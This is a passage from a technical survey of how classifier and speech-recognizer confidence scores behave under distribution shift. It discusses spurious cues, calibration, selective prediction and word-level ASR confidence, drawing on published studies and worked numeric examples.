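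The AUROC of 78.9% for unseen news subjects therefore depends on which subjects were left out. Confidence should fall on a story whose subject is halfway between two known ones, but it may stay high if the subject is close to just one. The news test also used only five known subjects, whereas an assistant may have many more intents, some with very similar wording.

### Spurious cues

A classifier can also be confidently wrong when all the labels still apply, if it relies on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training data but does not determine it. A common cue in natural language inference is word overlap, because a second sentence that reuses most of the first one's words usually follows from it. A classifier that learns this shortcut will get many MNLI pairs right but wrongly predict that "The actor thanked the judge" follows from "The judge thanked the actor".

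HANS is a collection of template-generated sentence pairs that tests for this shortcut. For a classifier trained on MNLI, softmax confidence separated HANS pairs from MNLI pairs with an AUROC of only 55.0%. Arora and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The cue is at least as strong in HANS as in training, so it produces a large lead for one label even though it no longer predicts the answer. In terms of the derivation, the network has learned the wrong p(s | y). The explanation is plausible, but they do not report how often the classifier was wrong on HANS, and the AUROC would be just as low if the classifier had been confident and right.

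Perplexity reached 98.3% on HANS, probably because HANS sentences are made from a few templates and so differ in structure from ordinary MNLI text. That does not show which HANS sentences the classifier will get wrong.

The language model did far worse on another set, in which each item pairs a sentence with a copy that has one word changed to its opposite, so that the two contradict each other despite sharing nearly all their words. The AUROC of perplexity was 4.5%, which means that GPT-2 gave these items a higher probability per token than ordinary MNLI pairs in more than 95% of comparisons. This happens because a language model can predict nearly every word of the copy with the first sentence as context. Suppose that each sentence has ten tokens and that every token in ordinary text has a probability of 1/50, so that an ordinary pair has a perplexity of 50. If nine tokens of the second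 sentence are copies with a probability of 0.9, and the changed word has a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity of the pair falls to about 10.

HANS pairs also share words, so repetition alone cannot determine the outcome. In HANS, the unusual structure of the templates presumably outweighs the effect of repetition. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 95.5% on the antonym items, but it would make the detector fail on HANS, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind of text to expect.

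Both scores also did poorly on other altered data. With "and true is true" appended five times to the first sentence, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 51.6% and perplexity only 19.6%, again because repeated phrases are easy to predict. IMDB reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse their sentiment were also hard to detect, with AUROCs of 63.7% for softmax confidence and 53.5% for perplexity. Such an edit may replace only a few words in a long review, which barely changes its average probability per token.

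### When topic or style affects the label

Two studies from 2026 show how easily a change that seems irrelevant to the task can produce confident errors. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a large RoBERTa classifier to distinguish human writing from machine-generated text. Their data covered ten domains, including news summaries, short stories and restaurant reviews. They held out each domain in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one left out. The labels and the set of text-generating models stayed the same, so only the domain changed.

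The classifier made 99.4% of its 10,000 predictions on unfamiliar domains with at least 95% confidence, but only 69% of these were right. It labelled 60.4% of the human texts as machine-generated with near certainty, and these errors account for almost all of its confident mistakes. Unlike the classifiers that moved from film reviews to Yelp, this one became less accurate while remaining confident.

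The likely reason is that the evidence depends on topic and style. The signs that separate human from machine writing may differ between a restaurant review and a scientific abstract, just as "unpredictable" can be praise for a thriller and a complaint about a kettle. The classifier still ranked machine text above human text quite well within each held-out domain, with an average AUROC of 93%, so much of the error came from human texts whose scores had moved above the old cut-off. That AUROC measures how well the classifier separates its two labels and does not show that its confidence could pick out the mistakes.

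The other study, *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026), examined fake-news detection. The researchers asked three small open language models from 2023 and 2024 whether articles were real or fake, without training them for the task, and used the softmax probability of the answer as the confidence. They then tested the models on versions of the articles rewritten by another language model, GPT-3.5, which made fake stories imitate CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones imitate tabloids, without changing whether they were true.

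Averaged over the four sets of rewritten articles, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, while confidence stayed high. For one of the nine combinations of model and data set, accuracy on the original articles was 86.9% and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6%. On the rewritten articles, its average ECE rose to about 34%, and its accuracy on the worst set was 37.1%, which is worse than guessing. In a separate comparison, neutral rewrites changed the ECE by at most 10 points, but sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 22 to 40 points.

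If fake articles are usually more sensational than real ones, style is evidence about the label, so it is a semantic feature by Arora and colleagues' definition. The rewriting made that evidence misleading, though a journalist would call style background because the facts had not changed. Whether a shift counts as background or semantic thus depends on what the classifier has learned to use, which its users often do not know. Singh and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all the restyled versions, and that sensational prose might make the models worse at any task. They did not test the second possibility, for example by asking the models for the topic of the same articles.

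### Does confidence rise with distance from the training data?

Another explanation for overconfidence is the structure of the networks. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence close to 1.

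The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with straight edges, and that every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. A straight line outward from the origin eventually stays in one region. From there on, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the distance, unless two classes have exactly the same slope. With two classes, a logit difference of 2 gives the leading class a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays this, because the difference still grows without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class to the network can prevent it.

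Strictly, the theorem does not cover even ordinary images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested it by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they brought the pixels back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for about 99% or more of the resulting images.

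The theorem applies even less directly to a transformer that reads text. The input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each represented by a fixed list of numbers, so a review can't be scaled up by an arbitrary factor. Transformers also usually normalize their internal representations, including the final one. The usual method, layer normalization, subtracts the average of the numbers in a representation, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Before the scale and offset are applied, a representation of 768 numbers, the size in the smaller RoBERTa, has a length of at most about 28, whatever the input. Since the classifier's weights are fixed after training, the difference between any two logits also has a maximum.

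In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a related result for infinitely wide networks. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. This guarantee depends on how training finds the weights. They also show that some networks with layer normalization fit the training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Their proof assumes training on squared error, which is unusual for softmax classifiers.

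Some direct evidence comes from a language model without this protection. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 XL with layer normalization removed. It predicted most text about as well as the original. But on three of 10,000 samples, which contained tokens or combinations of tokens absent from its training data, the negative log-probability of the correct next token reached 5 million. A wrong token's logit must therefore have been about 5 million higher than the correct one's. Three samples are not many, but a normalized representation would rule out a gap that large unless the output weights were enormous.

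But a classifier can still be overconfident when its logits are limited. With two classes, a lead of 10 for one logit over the other already gives a confidence of 0.99995. If the weights for the two classes differ by a vector of length 1, a representation of length 28 allows a lead of up to 28. The near-certain mistakes that Shen and colleagues found came from a transformer with layer normalization.

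Lowering a classifier's confidence on inputs far from its training data also doesn't necessarily lower it on closer ones. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Its average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but stayed at 76% on photographs of other objects from CIFAR-100. Most unfamiliar text is probably more like those photographs than like noise. A kettle review, for example, shares most of its words and grammar with a film review.

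## Can a text classifier's confidence still pick out its errors after a shift?

A text classifier's confidence can usually still pick out its errors after a shift, but less well than on familiar text. When questions come from a new source and the correct answer is still among the options, softmax confidence tends to stay higher on right answers than on wrong ones. It is of little use when a shortcut the classifier has learned misleads it, or when none of the options is right. Even where confidence still tends to be higher on right answers, calibration and thresholds can fail, and these problems need different fixes.

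### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table shows ten invented answers in order of confidence, with the coverage and risk that result from setting the threshold at each one.

| Threshold | Answer at that confidence | Coverage | Risk |
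|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Someone who needs 80% accuracy can set the threshold at 0.80, and the classifier will answer seven of the ten inputs. The area under the curve is the average risk over all thresholds, which is 15% here, and lower is better. Ranking the inputs at random would give 30% on average, the same as the overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with the three wrong answers last, would give 6.5%.

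The area also depends on accuracy. If six of the ten answers were wrong, even a perfect ordering would give an area of 26%. The area may therefore grow after a shift only because the classifier makes more mistakes, even if its confidence picks them out as well as before.

Suppose a shift makes the answers at 0.80 and 0.60 wrong but leaves every confidence unchanged. Accuracy falls from 70% to 50% while average confidence stays at 82%, so the classifier is now badly overconfident. At the old threshold, 29% of accepted answers are now wrong. But the ranking improves, with the AUROC for errors rising from 76% to 92%, and a threshold of 0.85 lowers the risk to 17%.

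Suppose instead that the shift makes the two most confident answers wrong. Accuracy is again 50%, but the AUROC is 40%, and no threshold gets the risk below 43%. A threshold can be reset with a few labelled examples, but fixing a bad ranking requires a different score or a better classifier.

### What pretraining improved

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared BERT and RoBERTa, both transformers pretrained on general text, with older models, including a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and an LSTM, a recurrent network. They trained each model on one of two film-review collections, SST-2 or IMDB, and tested its accuracy on the other. They also gave the SST-2 classifiers text that was not film reviews, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and measured how well softmax confidence detected it.

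| Model | Accuracy change, SST-2 to IMDB | Accuracy change, IMDB to SST-2 | AUROC for unfamiliar text | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | −6.8 | −7.6 | 54% | 88% |
| LSTM | −9.5 | −26.3 | 49% | 92% |
| BERT Base | −4.4 | −4.3 | 88% | 33% |
| BERT Large | −5.3 | −4.3 | 88% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | −2.8 | −3.4 | 89% | 43% |

The last column gives the share of ordinary reviews flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar texts. RoBERTa has the highest AUROC but more false alarms than either version of BERT, so the best average ranking doesn't guarantee the best result at a particular threshold. The bag-of-words model has an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, which means it is usually more confident about them than about film reviews.

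Pretraining reduced errors in these tests and made unfamiliar text easier to detect. But the detection test did not measure whether confidence was lower on the reviews a model got wrong.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied calibration instead. They trained classifiers on three tasks and tested each classifier on a related dataset. The first task is natural language inference, with a shift from SNLI to MNLI. The second is paraphrase detection, with a shift from Quora questions to tweets. The third is choosing the most plausible of four ways to continue a sentence, with a shift from SWAG to HellaSWAG, a harder dataset designed to mislead pretrained models. The table compares RoBERTa with ESIM, an older recurrent model.

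| Shift | Model | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | ESIM | 88.3% → 60.9% | 1.3% → 12.8% |
| SNLI to MNLI | RoBERTa | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.9% → 3.6% |
| Quora to Twitter | ESIM | 87.8% → 84.0% | 3.7% → 8.4% |
| Quora to Twitter | RoBERTa | 91.1% → 86.7% | 2.3% → 9.6% |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1% → 32.1% | 7.0% → 19.6% |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | RoBERTa | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.8% → 11.9% |

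RoBERTa was much less confident on HellaSWAG, the harder dataset, than on SWAG, but its accuracy fell even further. Its average confidence must have been at least 80% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG, because average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE.

On the Twitter paraphrase data, RoBERTa was no better calibrated than ESIM, although its accuracy fell by only four points. The labels may be part of the reason, since two tweets in that dataset are labeled as paraphrases if they share a link.

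Desai and Durrett also tried temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on familiar data. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI from 3.6% to 1.5%, but on HellaSWAG only from 11.9% to 11.2%. The best temperature for HellaSWAG was 2.77, compared with 1.10 for SWAG, and finding it would have required labelled examples from the new source.

Label smoothing worked much better on HellaSWAG. It trains a classifier to give the correct label a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1, and to divide the rest among the other labels. Smoothing lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG to 2.1% but raised it on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%, probably because it made the model less confident everywhere, which suited the hard questions but not the familiar ones.

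### Familiar and unfamiliar questions together

Users of a question-answering system will ask some questions like those it was trained on and some unlike them. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, built a test with equal numbers of each. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by choosing a span of words from the passage, so the possible spans act as the classes, and the softmax confidence is the probability of the chosen span.

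The unfamiliar half of the test came from one of five other collections, which included trivia, questions about news articles, and questions that require combining several facts. The model exactly matched a reference answer on 81% of the SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of the questions in each of four other collections, and 18% of those in the fifth, SearchQA.

The model was less confident on the unfamiliar questions, but its confidence fell by less than its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. An unfamiliar question at 0.65 therefore ranked above a SQuAD question at 0.6, even though the model was much more likely to have answered the SQuAD question correctly.

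Confidence can separate right answers from errors perfectly within each of two data sources but less well when the sources are mixed. Suppose a classifier's right answers to familiar questions have confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, and its wrong answer has 0.3. On unfamiliar questions, its right answer has 0.9 and its wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.65. The AUROC for detecting errors is 100% within each group but 67% when the groups are combined.

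Kamath and colleagues tried to fix this by training a confidence estimator, a model fitted on labelled outputs to predict whether each answer is right. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They fitted it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the five other collections, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and a different one of the five.

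They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They ran the model 30 times with different parts off and averaged the chosen answer's probability across the runs. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of collections.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, after also training BERT on another collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
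| Estimator fitted on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Estimator fitted on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Estimator using dropout, fitted on SQuAD and another collection | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The estimator still relied mostly on the softmax probabilities. Its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6% without them, and to 51.7% without the passage length. Passage lengths differ a lot between the collections, so this feature probably helps the estimator identify a question's source and adjust its score. The choice of extra collection also mattered. Adding either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, improved results on the other, but no collection helped much with HotpotQA, the one whose questions combine several facts.

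If engineers have labelled examples from the new source itself, they should use them to train the question-answering model rather than to fit an estimator. When Kamath and colleagues trained the model on such examples and used plain softmax confidence, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 16.4%, compared with 17.9% when they used the examples to fit an estimator (lower is better).

Exact-match marking makes an error detector look worse than it is, because it counts some acceptable answers as errors. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 TriviaQA answers that the estimator had scored as likely to be correct but that exact match had marked wrong. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter span than the reference. The same was true of 34 of 100 HotpotQA answers.

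Confidence failed more clearly on questions that had no answer in the passage. A model trained on the original SQuAD always chooses a span, so it gets every such question wrong. Kamath and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign that a question was unanswerable and chose the threshold that gave the best score on SQuAD 2.0, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The model scored 53.1%, little better than the 48.9% from always making the most common choice. These questions closely resemble answerable ones, so a wrong span can look like a much better answer than the other spans.

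### Which shifts spoil the ranking

The estimator had almost no advantage over softmax confidence when the test questions came only from SQuAD or only from an unfamiliar collection. Kamath and colleagues conclude that softmax confidence performs well when the data are not mixed. But the two scores would also perform similarly if both ranked the unfamiliar questions poorly.

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) provide figures that help to tell these cases apart in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks in IID, OOD, and Adversarial Settings*. They trained BERT on question answering, duplicate detection (deciding whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing) and natural language inference. They used 17 data sets and fitted their estimators on familiar data only. The table gives areas under the risk-coverage curve, averaged separately over the familiar and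 shifted test sets. The estimator in the table is a random forest like that of Kamath and colleagues.

| Trained on | Familiar data, softmax | Other sources, softmax | Other sources, dropout | Other sources, estimator | Adversarial data, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions) | 6.7% | 46.7% | 44.4% | 45.9% | 33.7% |
| QQP (duplicates) | 2.0% | 31.7% | 23.6% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| MRPC (duplicates) | 6.1% | 40.5% | 38.2% | 39.8% | 63.9% |
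| SNLI (inference) | 2.8% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 32.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 5.5% | 16.5% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| DNLI (inference) | 7.4% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 52.4% | 51.9% |

Finding out whether the ranking got worse requires separating it from the fall in accuracy. In a large test set with an error rate of e, a random order gives an area of e. A perfect order puts all the right answers first, so the risk stays at zero until they run out, and the area is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

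Varshney and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same question collections as Kamath and colleagues, whose error rates were 19% on SQuAD and 61% on average elsewhere. With those rates, the area under the risk-coverage curve on SQuAD would be 19% if answers were ranked randomly and 2% if they were ranked perfectly. Ranking by softmax confidence gave 6.7%, about 72% of the way from random to perfect. On the other collections, random ranking would give 61% and perfect ranking 26%, so the observed 46.7% is only about 41% of the way.

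The ranking therefore got worse but was still much better than random. This estimate is rough, because the two studies used separately trained models and may have selected the questions differently. For the mixed test, Kamath and colleagues' own figures give 64%. Softmax confidence can score higher there than on unfamiliar questions alone because ranking familiar questions above unfamiliar ones adds to its score.

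Selective prediction can be impractical even when confidence ranks a classifier's answers usably. The classifier trained on DNLI, a collection of sentences from dialogues, was tested on the other inference collections. Averaged over all thresholds, 53.6% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Results were worse still on the adversarial duplicates from PAWS, where scrambling words produces pairs of sentences that share most of their vocabulary but may differ in meaning. The task has only two answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. An area of 61% or 64% means either that the classifier was wrong at least that often or that errors were more common among its more confident answers. Either way, accepting the most confident answers would have been unsafe. The classifier probably relied on word overlap, a shortcut that HANS also exploits.

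For natural language inference, adversarial data raised the area less. The classifier trained on MNLI had an area of 28.4% on adversarial data and 16.5% on data from other sources. The adversarial tests combined several kinds of alteration, including HANS, spelling errors and added phrases, so the average does not show which of them made the ranking worse.

No alternative was consistently much better than softmax confidence. On data from other sources, dropout cut the area for the QQP model from 31.7% to 23.6% but slightly increased it for the SNLI model. A BERT-based estimator, which read the whole text instead of a few features, was usually far worse, with an area of 60.3% when the SQuAD model faced other question collections. Varshney and colleagues write that every alternative did worse than softmax on adversarial data, although their results include small gains from dropout and the random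 forest in question answering.

Label smoothing barely changed the areas on other sources for natural language inference. The area rose from 16.5% to 16.9% for the classifier trained on MNLI and fell from 23.3% to 22.4% for the one trained on SNLI. Label smoothing greatly improved RoBERTa's calibration on HellaSWAG, but there is little sign here that it helps find errors.

### Language models fine-tuned as classifiers

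Larger language models can also classify text, either after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) or with a few examples in the prompt. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on BOSS, a collection of shifted test sets they built to be harder than earlier ones. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), BOSS covers five tasks, including sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. Each task has one familiar data set and three shifted ones. On the shifted data, large language models with examples in the prompt did better than small fine-tuned models, but both had difficulty. This comparison concerns how many errors the models make, not whether confidence can identify them.

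In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in such models. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model from 2024, on ARC-Easy, which contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The softmax covered only the option letters. They then tested the model on harder questions from the same kind of exams (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ) and questions about everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA). For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model directly on ARC-Challenge and SciQ.

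| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 99.2% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 98.1% |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| SciQ | SciQ | 93.4% | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2% | 98.6% |

If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, the last column is its average confidence. On that assumption, its confidence fell by only two points from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy fell by 21. This is a much clearer case of accuracy falling while confidence barely changes than RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, where confidence dropped by at least 27 points.

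However, the shift caused little of the overconfidence. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 18.3% after training on ARC-Easy and 17.2% after training on ARC-Challenge itself. On SciQ, the corresponding figures were 6.7% and 6.4%. Fine-tuning had made the model give nearly every answer very high confidence, so it was poorly calibrated wherever the questions were hard.

Xie and colleagues found that most of this certainty came late in training. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while the ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. This fits the finding by Kamath and colleagues that BERT, trained on SQuAD for only two passes through the data, was not overconfident on familiar questions. They suggested this was partly because pretrained models need only short training.

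To prevent the late rise, Xie and colleagues save a copy of the model from before fine-tuning or from its first few steps. They penalise the model during training if its probabilities move far from the copy's. A second penalty compares the copy's internal features for each question with the average features of each answer class, and discourages high confidence on questions that are not clearly closest to one class.

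For a model trained on ARC-Easy, this method reduced the ECE from 18.3% to 9.3% on ARC-Challenge and from 25.4% to 12.5% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell by two points on ARC-Challenge and rose by one on CommonsenseQA. Label smoothing, which had worked well for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, left the ECE at 18.7% and 21.8%, though Xie and colleagues used a weaker version.

They did not report how well Llama3-8B's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. A model whose confidence averages 98% could still rank them well if its wrong answers were at 95% and its right ones at 99.9%. A threshold would then have to separate values very close to 100%, where rounding or small changes in the logits could change which answers it accepts.

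## What does a speech recognizer's confidence score measure?

In many current speech recognizers, the basic confidence score is the probability of each token, given the audio and the tokens already in the transcript. This differs from the probability that a word is right. Software has to combine the token scores into word scores, and a word that the recognizer leaves out gets no score. When the scores of nine systems were used to flag errors in ordinary recordings, with no deliberate shift, only about half of the wrong words were flagged, and about half of the flagged words were right.

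### From lattices to single tokens

Older recognizers combined separate models of sounds and word sequences. They stored competing transcripts in a lattice, a network of words in which each path is one possible transcript. Suppose a speaker says something that could be "great ape" or "grey tape", and the lattice holds four paths with these invented probabilities:

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
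| a great ape | 0.40 |
| the great ape | 0.15 |
| a grey tape | 0.30 |
| the grey tape | 0.15 |

The confidence in "ape" is 0.55, the total probability of the paths that contain it. *A comparison of word graph and n-best list based confidence measures* (Wessel, Macherey and Ney, 1999) found that such probabilities clearly outperformed other kinds of confidence measures, and that they worked better when calculated from a lattice than from a list of the best transcripts.

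End-to-end recognizers use a single network to turn audio into text. Many have a decoder that writes one token at a time, and its softmax depends on the audio and every earlier token. Writing "a great" rules out the alternative "grey tape", and the softmax might then give "ape" a probability of 0.98. That probability assumes "a great" is right, while the lattice's 0.55 also accounts for the chance that "a great" is wrong.

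Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, explain why these recognizers do not calculate the confidence score that a lattice provides. Each prediction depends on all the preceding text, so paths cannot merge as they do in a lattice, and summing over all the alternatives would take far too much computation. The decoder also learns to predict each token from correct preceding text, so its calibration after a mistake is uncertain.

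The earlier text can also make a token probable when the audio gives it little support. After "thank you very", the word "much" is a good guess even if the speaker mumbles it. *Beyond WER* (2025) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, transcribed the Turkish word "Silahlar" ("weapons") as "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"). After the first few letters of the greeting, the rest is easy to predict from the text alone. The paper doesn't give token probabilities for this example, so it doesn't show that Whisper was confident.

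Li and colleagues compared an older recognizer with an end-to-end one by keeping only the utterances whose confidence exceeded a threshold. Both had a word error rate (WER) of 7% to 8% on the full set of clear audiobook recordings. As the threshold rose, the older recognizer's WER fell steadily, but the end-to-end recognizer's WER spiked sharply. Few utterances remain at high thresholds, so a handful of bad transcripts with high confidence could have caused the spike.

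On clear speech, dependence on earlier tokens may do little harm to how well confidence ranks correct words above wrong ones. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) compares two ways of running one network on the same kind of audiobook recordings. Softmax confidence detected wrong words with an AUROC of 92.9% using CTC, which predicts each frame without using earlier tokens, and 91.9% using the decoder, which depends on them. The comparison is approximate because the two methods made different mistakes.

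### Correct words with low scores

A recognizer's confidence can also be too low. Most recognizers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and chooses the one with the highest overall score at the end. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.50 and "great" has 0.40, but the most likely next word has a probability of 0.60 after "grey" and "ape" has 0.95 after "great". "Great ape" then scores 0.38 (0.40 × 0.95), and the best option starting with "grey" scores 0.30 (0.50 × 0.60). The recognizer chooses "great", but its confidence in that word is still only 0.40.

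Jia and Van hamme point out that a token ranked second at its step can't have a confidence above 1/2, and a token ranked third can't have one above 1/3. When such tokens are correct, their scores are systematically too low. The same recognizer may be overconfident about other tokens, and a single temperature cannot correct both problems. Wullach and Chazan (2023), in *Don't Be So Sure! Boosting ASR Decoding via Confidence Relaxation*, found that recognizers built on networks pretrained with self-supervised learning, which needs no transcripts, tend to give exceptionally confident predictions. This may leave beam search with few real alternatives.

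Average calibration error can hide these problems because most words in a good transcript are correct and have high confidence. In Jia and Van hamme's main test, the ECE for words was 1.7%, but confidence and accuracy differed by 17.9 percentage points in the worst bin.

*ASR Confidence Estimation using True Class Lexical Similarity Score* (Nagarathna, Thishyan Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger ECE of 27% for a Hindi CTC recognizer. Each word's score was the average of its token probabilities, excluding blanks. The paper attributes the high ECE to overconfidence, but the recognizer's WER was only 11.6%. Overconfidence would be greatest if every word scored 100%, and the ECE would then equal the share of words in its output that were wrong, which cannot exceed the WER. So if the ECE was calculated in the usual way, more than half of it must come from scores that were too low.

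### From tokens to words

Suppose a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The minimum is 0.60, the product is 0.51 and the mean is 0.82. A recognizer that flags words scoring below 0.7 would flag this one if it used the minimum or the product, but not if it used the mean.

Jia and Van hamme use the mean of a word's token probabilities, which they describe as the expected share of correct tokens. But one wrong token makes the whole word wrong, and the mean can be high even when one token has a low probability. A word with three tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.40 has a mean of 0.84 but a product of 0.39.

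The product's tendency to fall with length is useful here, because *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) found that words with more tokens were more often wrong. The paper compared the minimum, mean and sum of the log-probabilities; the sum ranks words in the same order as the product. Over four test sets, the sum and the minimum were significantly better than the mean, though the differences were small. On clear audiobook recordings, the AUROCs were 82.4% for the sum, 82.5% for the minimum and 80.9% for the mean. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports the same pattern for Whisper.

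The choice of recognizer can matter more. Jia and Van hamme used the mean and got an AUROC of 93.1% on the same audiobook test set. Their recognizer had a WER of 4.6%, compared with 2.7% for Oneață and colleagues, who also used a separate language model to help choose the words. Either difference could have affected how easy the errors were to detect.

Different tokens can also spell the same word. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "morning", which a recognizer can write as "mor" and "ning" or as "morn" and "ing". If "mor" has a probability of 0.50 and "morn" has 0.45, the first token looks doubtful even though both lead to the right word. *Pisets* notes that Whisper likewise divides the probability of the spoken word "cat" among several sequences, including "cat" and "Cat".

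A wrong word can also consist entirely of correct tokens. *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) gives the example of "song" transcribed as "son g". *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2021) gives another, in which "good morning" becomes "go morning". The token "go" is the start of "good", so its high score may be justified. The recognizer makes its mistake at the next step, when it starts "morning" instead of writing "od". If that step has a low probability, it lowers the score of "morning", which is correct.

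### Words that are missing

When a recognizer leaves out a whole word, there is no token to score. Suppose a doctor says "do not take the tablets" and the transcript is "do take the tablets". All four written words are right, so high confidence in each is justified, but the WER is 20% and the advice is reversed. Qiu, He and colleagues explain that the average word score estimates the share of written words that are right, not the WER, which also counts omitted words.

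Choosing the most confident transcripts can favour those with words missing. *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) examined this effect in automatic transcripts selected for training. Raising the minimum average confidence to about 0.8 reduced all types of error, but raising it further selected transcripts with progressively more deletions. This is probably because leaving out a difficult word removes a low score from the average.

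To detect deletions, Qiu and colleagues trained an extra network to predict how many words were missing before, between and after the words the recognizer wrote. In one synthetic recording, the recognizer dropped the street name "upsal" and wrote the next word, "at", as "absolut". An estimator trained only on written words gave "absolut" a confidence of 0.62. A version also trained to predict deletions and judge whole utterances gave it 0.24. On voice searches, adding deletion prediction alone modestly reduced the typical error in estimating an utterance's accuracy, from 0.226 to 0.216.

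### What training changes

The training method affects softmax confidence as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues trained an end-to-end recognizer on 100 hours of audiobooks with five kinds of regularization, techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They also trained five more recognizers, each without one of the techniques. The table gives results on clear recordings and on a harder set.

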